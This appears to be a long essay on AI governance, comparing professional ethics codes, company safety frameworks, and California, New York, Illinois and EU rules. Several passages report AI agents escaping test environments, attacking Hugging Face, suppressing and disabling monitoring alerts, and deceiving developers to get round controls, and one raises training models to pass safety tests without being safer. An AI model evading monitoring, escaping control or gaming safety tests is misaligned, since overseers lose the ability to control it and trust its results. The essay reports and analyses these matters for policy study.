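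*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic later disclosed a pause of several weeks. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had signed the statement, asked whether this was a "success story" for it. The statement may have made a pause easier to justify, but both companies paused after their models had attacked real systems during tests, which would have been reason enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were "ad hoc decisions" and that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, which was similar to what the signers had asked for.

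Neither the statement nor the 70 public comments in akrolsmir's copy refer to a professional code. Most of the comments are about competition between companies, the need for international coordination, or fear of losing control of AI. A few are about responsibility. Klaudia Krawiecka, a security engineer at Meta, wrote that "we owe future generations" a technology deployed with intention, and Mathieu Lariviere, also of Meta, wrote that every individual has a responsibility for how AI develops. Both described a personal or shared moral duty, and neither mentioned belonging to a profession. The comments come from only about 6% of the signers, so others may have had a code in mind.

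The signers had little practical reason to cite a professional code. They worried that companies could not slow down alone, and the ACM and AAAI codes do not bind companies. Yet a shared code could in principle help with this, as Luegenbiehl and Davis argue it does for engineers. If AI developers at every company agreed not to automate AI research until certain safeguards were in place, no company could easily hire others to do it. None of the public comments proposes this. The signers wanted governments to coordinate the companies instead.

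### Military contracts and resignations

Employees had also organised across companies earlier in 2026, over military work. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. Google nevertheless signed its classified-network agreement with the Pentagon.

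Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind researchers who resigned in October, had both signed "Pacing the Frontier". When Liguori criticized the military contracts, she judged Google by its own stated values rather than by a professional code.

A professional code would not have helped her much. ACM deliberately allows its members to work in defence, and an engineer who objects to a lawful military contract is in much the same position as the engineer in Case 82-5. She may protest or leave as a matter of conscience, but colleagues who stay haven't broken the code. The employees who warned about losing control of AI could have made a stronger case under the codes, because they feared a danger to the public.

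## Who can enforce or change the rules

AI principles seldom name anyone to handle complaints. Employees who thought Google had abandoned its principles could protest or resign, but they had nowhere to file a complaint, and Google could drop the list of AI uses it had ruled out in 2018 by publishing a new version. Licensing boards and professional societies have disciplinary procedures, but these apply only to individuals. The main change for companies is that some governments have begun to back safety frameworks with fines.

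### Complaints against individuals

State licensing boards can investigate complaints against licensed engineers and revoke their licences. After the Kansas City walkway collapse, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers it held responsible for the structural design. They could no longer practise engineering in the state, even if their employer or clients disagreed with the decision.

ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics hears complaints that a member has broken the code. ACM's description of the committee doesn't list possible penalties, and there seems to be no public record of a case about AI work.

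Under AAAI's code, members who notice a breach should raise it with the person concerned when that is reasonable, and should "consider reporting" it to the society. The Executive Council or a committee may then review the report and discipline the member responsible, with penalties up to suspension or expulsion. Neither the member who notices the breach nor the society has to act.

### How a company polices its own framework

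When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it also listed the ways it had fallen short of the first version. It said it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the policy's safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale.

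These lapses were minor, and outsiders would probably not have learned of them if Anthropic had kept quiet. But the company that missed the deadline was also the one that concluded the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work.

Anthropic now has more outside checks, including a yearly compliance review. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave the Trust the power to elect some of Anthropic's directors. The Trust also has the power to approve outside reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a lenient one. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly.

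Employees can also act as a check. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular security clearance. A researcher who knows a test went badly can therefore see whether the report includes the result, and can use the anonymous reporting channel if it doesn't.

These checks mostly produce information and can rarely block a release. The yearly reviewer examines procedures but doesn't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Trust has to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic bases its decision to go ahead at least partly on the argument that its competitors' models are already dangerous. Anthropic argues that broader outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help such organisations get started by committing to work with them.

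A company can change its rules much faster than a professional society can. ACM adopted its 2018 code 18 months after releasing the first public draft. Anthropic revised its safety framework twice in April 2026.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

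The table draws on the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois dates and fines are those of the signed law, as given in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The other Illinois details come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version.

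| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | The same, with a description "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 |
| Report on each new frontier model | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release |
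| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

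SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company decides what to promise on each, but it must follow its framework after publishing it. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets the same maximum fine for breaking the framework as for failing to publish one. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) contains an equivalent rule.

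The company can still rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. If this rule had applied in 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI might have had to explain why they made their promises vaguer.

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. The public can't request these summaries or the incident reports. From 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on incidents without naming the companies.

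California's legislators had considered stricter rules. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a history of the bill, shows that an earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a $500 million-a-year company, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large.

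New York adds a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid a share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement at least every two years. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Registration is much weaker than a licence, because the statement covers owners and contact details, and the company doesn't have to show that its models are safe.

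Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The lead auditor signs a report describing any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

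The signature on the audit resembles an engineer's seal, but it certifies only that the results are correct. An auditor can find that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was strict enough.

### The European code of practice

The European Union sets duties in the AI Act and explains how to meet them in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue for developers of these models.

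Signatories must write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each such model before putting it on the European market. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

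The code requires companies to publish summaries of this only where the summaries are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information that both SB 53 and the code require.

The possible fines are far higher than in the American states. The Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave the Commission this power from August 2026.

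### Has any company broken these laws?

No court appears to have fined a company under SB 53 so far, but there has been at least one detailed allegation of a violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

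OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, which both frameworks cover, but weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

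California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

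According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This later discovery might come closer to the definition, but whether OpenAI had to report it to the state would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much their behaviour added to catastrophic risk.

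On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

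No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

The older laws may prove more powerful than SB 53, whose penalty clause provides only for fines. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, though he would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The suit also shows that a company can face legal action over safety promises that misled people, even where no AI law applies.

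### Do penalties lead companies to promise less?

A state that fines companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. For example, if a company's draft framework promises six weeks of testing for biological weapons risks on every model, its lawyers may suggest promising "adequate" testing instead. The company could still test for six weeks, but it would be much less likely to be fined if it stopped after three.

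Anthropic's conduct is some evidence for this objection. Williams and Freund note that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI has likewise kept its Preparedness Framework alongside the document it wrote for regulators. A company with two documents can limit what it promises in the legally binding one and remain free to revise the more ambitious promises in the other. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause.

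The timing is weak evidence that SB 53 caused that change. Anthropic blamed competition and the difficulty of meeting its strictest requirements alone, and a possible $1 million fine seems trivial next to the cost of pausing. A company's legal framework can also be stronger than its voluntary policy in some respects. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, so Anthropic's legal framework has to address them. OpenAI's legal framework likewise added loss of control.

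Putting commitments in a second, voluntary policy may not protect a company completely. SB 53 bans developers from making any misleading statement about how they manage catastrophic risk, including claims about a voluntary policy. Anthropic could still openly weaken its voluntary policy, but it could be fined for falsely claiming to follow it.

The objection is therefore most convincing about how specific the promises are. SB 53 determines which subjects a company must address, but not how many weeks of testing are enough or how much risk is too much. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them, and other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that specific promises can lead to such accusations.

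Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting some of the requirements themselves. The European code names four risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI's legal framework includes the same four. A signatory can't avoid assessing one of them, such as loss of control, by leaving it out of its own framework. Licensing boards similarly hold engineers to the profession's standard of care, even if they never promised to meet it.

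## Whether reading a code changes an engineer's decisions

For most AI developers, a professional code can make a difference only if it affects what they decide when nobody is going to punish them. In 2018 three researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether ACM's code does this, using a vignette experiment, in which people read short descriptions of situations and say what they would do. Gogoll and colleagues cited this experiment in their critique of codes. There appears to be no direct replication.

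### The 2018 experiment

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) describe the experiment in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They first interviewed software engineering researchers about ethical decisions at work, but concluded that people might not remember any or might not want to discuss their own. So they turned to an online forum where programmers had asked questions about ethics, and sorted 82 posts into six themes: when to report a problem, collecting user data, intellectual property, code quality, honesty to customers, and managing people and time.

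The researchers wrote vignettes from these posts and added some from an earlier study of business students. They tested 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and kept 11, preferring those on which the students disagreed, because people don't need a code to answer an easy question.

The participants were 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 of them (29 students and 49 professionals) to read that ACM's code was the backbone of the company's culture. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The other 90 read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture.

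Each vignette offered two actions and an "unsure" option. One vignette resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car code that an engineer had taken home. In it, participants could download the data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the eleven vignettes, for students or for professionals. The researchers recorded students' visits to the web page with the code, and the result was the same when they excluded two students who had barely looked at it. They did not track the professionals, so some may have skimmed the code or ignored it.

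Critics of ethics guidelines soon cited the result. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI guidelines, called it "disillusioning". The headline of the university's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), overstates the evidence. In the release, Murphy-Hill said more carefully that the team had been "unable to find any effect".

### What the null result rules out

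The professionals' answers to the vignette on collecting user data show how much the experiment could have missed:

| | Option A | Unsure | Option B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the code | 15 (31%) | 5 (10%) | 29 (59%) | 49 |
| Did not see it | 22 (39%) | 8 (14%) | 26 (46%) | 56 |

The published table labels the options only A and B, so it shows whether the groups differed but not which answer was more ethical. Professionals who saw the code chose B 13 percentage points more often than those who didn't. If the code had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about a fifth of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a 6-point fall in the share choosing B to a 32-point rise.

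An experiment with groups of this size needs a true difference of about 27 points, such as a rise from 46% to 73%, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the smaller student groups, the difference would have to be about 35 points. If the code moved 13% of professionals from one answer to the other, an experiment like this would detect the change only about one time in four. Detecting it reliably would take about 240 people in each group. The researchers acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

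These figures are for a single test, but the researchers ran eleven, one for each vignette, so they had to set a stricter standard. On one of the intellectual property vignettes, 71% of professionals with the code chose option A, against 50% without it. Tested alone, this gap would be significant. But eleven tests have a fair chance of producing one such gap by luck, and after the researchers corrected for this, the gap was no longer significant. The students' answers suggest the caution was right, because 45% of students with the code and 47% without it chose option A.

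The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that a quick look at ACM's code greatly changes developers' decisions. It could still change one decision in ten, which would be worthwhile given how little time the code takes to read. McNamara and colleagues might have detected a small, consistent effect by combining each person's answers across all eleven vignettes, but they would first have had to decide which option was ethical in each.

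Some vignettes also left little room for the code to improve students' decisions. In the one about taking data home, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office instead, whether or not they had seen the code.

The 90 people in the comparison group had just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards. If that sentence made them more careful, the experiment measured only what ACM's text adds to a general reminder about ethics, and a comparison with people who got no reminder might have had a different result. On the other hand, participants risked nothing by giving the ethical answer. A real developer may have a deadline and a manager who wants the data, so a code that didn't change answers in the experiment may be even less likely to change decisions at work.

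### Students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal

Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to detect an official inspection and reduce their pollution until it was over. Its software engineers complained to their managers but did not tell the authorities.

After the vignettes, the researchers asked participants whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none had been willing to write software that evades a test. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students were willing. McNamara and colleagues found this difference significant and suggested that well-known cases might influence developers where a code does not.

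This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal. Students who follow news about corporate misconduct may already care more about ethics. Students who had just refused to write the software may have been more likely to think of Volkswagen when the question came. Even if knowing the story did change their answers, they may have learned mainly that companies get caught. Researchers could test whether the story changes answers by showing it to a random half of a new group before the vignettes.

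The professionals' answers are more worrying. If the table lists the options in the same order for both groups, 42 of the 105 professionals (43% of those who had seen ACM's code and 38% of those who had not) were willing to write the test-evading software. Only one mentioned Volkswagen. AI developers may face a similar question, since a company could train a model to behave well on a safety test without making it safer for users.

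### Studies of business codes

Researchers have studied company codes for much longer than codes for software developers, with mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. One of those two was the study of business students from which McNamara's team borrowed its method.

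Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also disagree. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, found that codes had a significant positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top managers. A year later, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* reviewed more than 30 years of research into unethical decisions at work. *Effective, but not all the time*, a later paper on the design of codes, reports that this meta-analysis found that having a code was associated with less ethical intentions and behaviour, while enforcing one was associated with more ethical behaviour.

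These studies are hard to interpret partly because many of them compare companies that have codes with companies that don't. A company may write a code because of a recent scandal, which would make codes look harmful, or a well-run company may have both a code and honest managers, which would make codes look useful. The finding on enforcement is more plausible, since people have an obvious reason to follow enforced rules, but *Good apples in good barrels* notes that it rests on a limited number of studies.

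An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different companies. In *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?* (Davidson and Stevens, 2013), people played a game in pairs. An investor decided how much money to give a manager, who received triple that amount and chose how much to give back. If the investor gave $5, for example, the manager received $15 and could keep all of it.

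Some pairs played without a code. In others, the manager saw a code of ethics before each round, and the investor knew this. In a third group, the manager could also sign the code electronically, and the investor could see whether the manager had signed. The code alone did not lead managers to return more. Investors expected more from managers who had seen it, were disappointed, and handed over less as the game went on. When managers could also choose to sign the code, they returned more and investors trusted them more.

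This agrees with McNamara and colleagues' result, and the measure is better, because Davidson and Stevens recorded what people did with the money rather than what they said they would do. It also suggests that a public promise can change behavior even when reading a code does not. ACM members agree to the code when they renew their membership, but the people who use their software have no easy way of knowing that. An engineer's seal is closer to the signature in the game, because the client can see it. The game was much simpler than a software company, though, because one person made the decision and it was obvious who would lose by it.

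*Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a survey of 613 management accountants, gives little support to the idea that codes also encourage people to report misconduct by others. Accountants whose organisations had codes perceived less wrongdoing there, but they were no more inclined to report unethical behaviour they had seen.

### What AI practitioners know and use

A code can't guide developers who have never heard of it. In the 2018 experiment, more than 60% of both the professionals and the students did not know that ACM had a code of ethics before the researchers mentioned it. Of the 105 professionals, 51 were familiar with ACM and 39 knew about its code. Of the 63 students, 29 were familiar with ACM and 24 knew about the code.

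Newer research is mostly about company policies, guidelines and software tools for responsible AI, such as programs that check a model for bias. The most thorough summary is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies.

Developers have become more aware of AI ethics. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In later studies, even people with no special responsibility for ethics could explain why it mattered. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

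Companies have also changed their routines. Testing for bias used to depend on individual enthusiasts, and some developers found problems only by accident. Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular procedures and dedicated staff. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

However, more than 120 of the 161 papers found that practitioners, including those responsible for this work, often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. Many who used fairness software did not understand how its measures differed, even though the measures can give opposite answers, as in the example of the program for criminal defendants. In a 2023 study, developers applied every measure their software offered and then picked some to support the claim that a model was fair. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in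 20 countries in which most recognised principles such as transparency and privacy, but few had any formal education in ethics.

Over 100 of the papers in Deng and colleagues' review also found that guidelines and tools were too general for practitioners' daily work, which supports the critics of general codes. But practitioners did use documents that fitted their jobs. Some said a Google guidebook for AI designers had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked, and others rewrote the items on a fairness checklist to suit their own projects. A text can apparently change what developers notice if it deals with their own work.

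Almost all this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two of the 161 included a controlled experiment. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and after several years of publicity, most know what they are supposed to say. The review is therefore good evidence about the obstacles practitioners face, but weak evidence that guidelines have changed their decisions. It also includes few studies from Asia and does not cover the events of 2026.

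Smaller surveys add little evidence. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) reports that practitioners acknowledge that ethics is important but don't act on it. However, the researchers wrote to 40 self-driving car companies and received only nine responses.

### Whether practitioners can act on what they know

A developer who knows what a code requires may still lack the authority to do it. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in different countries and industries for *Who Speaks for Ethics?* More than half said their employer's software raised ethical issues, most often over privacy. The last three rows of the table cover only this group:

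| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical | 68 of 181 (38%) |
| They could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an ethical issue | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| They rarely or never told senior colleagues what they thought | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Their views rarely or never influenced the final product | 31 of 116 (27%) |

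Most people who noticed a problem felt able to do something about it at least some of the time. That is better than the literature on whistleblowing would suggest, but these were ordinary problems, such as collecting too much data or neglecting disabled users, and few would have required a company to cancel a product. The sample also came from a paid survey website and deliberately included groups that earlier surveys had neglected. About a third of respondents lived in Africa. The percentages may therefore be quite different for the staff of a frontier AI company.

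Deng and colleagues' review of AI work is less encouraging. More than 120 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing products. In two recent studies, practitioners said short deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. Leaders often resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch, which is when a code that puts the public first would matter most. Some practitioners responded by moving to other work.

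In the 2018 experiment, McNamara and colleagues gave every participant the role of lead developer and asked what they would do, as if the decision were theirs. Many real developers can only make a recommendation, so even if a code improved every developer's judgement, it would affect products less than it affected answers to a questionnaire.

### Training, shared expectations and refusal

Defenders of codes can reply that nobody expects a single reading to change anyone's behaviour. McNamara and colleagues themselves mention that a code can also help an organisation train its staff, let employees think about a problem before it arises, and give them a reason to decline an unethical request. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) proposes that a company code's impact depends partly on its content and how often the company communicates about it.

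The argument about refusal is the most important one for AI developers. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that if an engineer refuses, the replacement would refuse too. This depends on how the whole profession behaves. It could be true even if reading the code had no effect on anybody, because engineers might learn the standard from colleagues instead. A questionnaire can't test the argument, because people answer it alone, with no manager making demands and no replacement waiting.

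However, if developers share an expectation, it should be visible in what they say they would do. About 40% of the professionals in the 2018 experiment seem to have been willing to write software to cheat an official test, which is about as clear a case as a code could have. An employer who wanted that software could easily have replaced a developer who refused. The sample was small and the situation imaginary, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that software developers already share the standard that ACM wrote down.

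The claim that codes work slowly, through training, is easier to defend, though nobody has tested it properly for AI developers. A company could randomly assign some teams to spend a year discussing their own projects using ACM's code, while other teams worked as usual. It could then compare how many problems each group reported, how often they delayed a release, and how many faults outsiders found later. Until somebody runs such a trial, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis with no more direct evidence than the claim that codes don't work at all.

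Practitioners who want their company to act often use arguments that don't depend on a code. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, they frequently warned managers about existing or expected regulation, which worked especially well in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. Some also pointed to customer demand or the risk to the company's reputation. A developer can use these arguments with a manager who has never heard of the ACM, but they work only where the law or the market already favours caution. A professional code would be most useful to a developer whose company could legally and profitably release something dangerous, but researchers have hardly studied that situation.

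## Whether company commitments have changed what gets built and released

A company's commitment has made a difference only if the company would have decided something differently without it. A company that already tests every model for dangerous abilities before release can promise to do so and keep the promise without changing anything. A broken promise may still have had an effect, because a company that tests three weeks late might never have tested without the promise.

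Outsiders can often find out what a framework required and what the company did, but not what the company would have done without the framework. They have to judge the framework's effect from the timing and cost of the company's decision and the reasons it gave. The most convincing evidence would be an expensive decision that the framework clearly required and that the company had little other reason to make.

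### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and report what their models could and could not do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these promises.

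The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed the commitments less than six months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

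Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The researchers judged each of the 16 companies on three indicators, and only about eight of the 48 judgements were positive. Eleven companies scored zero. Some companies mostly don't develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them. Others may have had good security but not described it publicly, since the details could help a thief.

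The study measured what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, not whether they had changed their conduct. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could fulfil the others privately and score zero on them. A high score can also reflect what a company was doing before it made the commitments. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and may have been the companies that already published the most. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions, for example six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

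### Anthropic's tests and its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's first safety framework set deadlines, so its effect is a little easier to see. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and explained that its staff had used the extra time to get better performance out of the model. Reporting such a short delay suggests that the company was working to the schedule, and it probably tested more often than it would have without one.

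The policy's safety margin caused more trouble, because Anthropic had no way to confidently predict what a larger model would be able to do. It relied on observation and rough estimates, then revised the policy to acknowledge this. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance. It did not mention delaying any release because a test was late or incomplete. The framework seems to have affected how often Anthropic tested its models, but nothing in this episode suggests that it affected which models Anthropic released.

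The ASL-3 safeguards are better evidence that commitments affect releases. Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold for dangerous weapons unless it could make a good case that the model was below it. The policy therefore required stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, a commercial model, and Anthropic first applied them, as a precaution, when it released the model on 22 May 2025.

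Anthropic had also prepared for this by publishing security plans seven months earlier. Employees would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key to access the model weights, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices. Anthropic made these plans before it had a model that needed them, which is the main purpose of an if-then commitment. However, it relaxed the framework's rule on insiders eight days before the release.

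Anthropic might have added its filters even if its policy had not required them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling a critic that the company saw worrying results in trials of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and that it has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. That evidence would give any company good reason to install filters. But Anthropic reported those attempts in the autumn of 2026, so they better explain why it kept the filters than why it introduced them.

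OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it applied its "High" safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent. The two companies had similar written triggers and acted within two months of each other. Neither cancelled a release, so the frameworks changed only the conditions under which people could use the models.

### Restrictions that no safety framework required

Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal angered a very large customer, so it is good evidence that the company was serious about those two limits. But Anthropic set them as conditions for a customer, not as part of its safety framework, which covers dangerous abilities and has no rule on surveillance or on the weapons an army may build.

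By May 2026 Google and seven other companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal probably changed what it sold more than what the military could buy.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for use in cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations.

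This was a much larger restriction than the ASL-3 filters, but the framework did not cause it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.0 of the policy, which had taken effect six weeks earlier, no longer referred to cyber operations. In the risk assessment that the policy did require, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, so the policy would have allowed it to sell the model to everyone.

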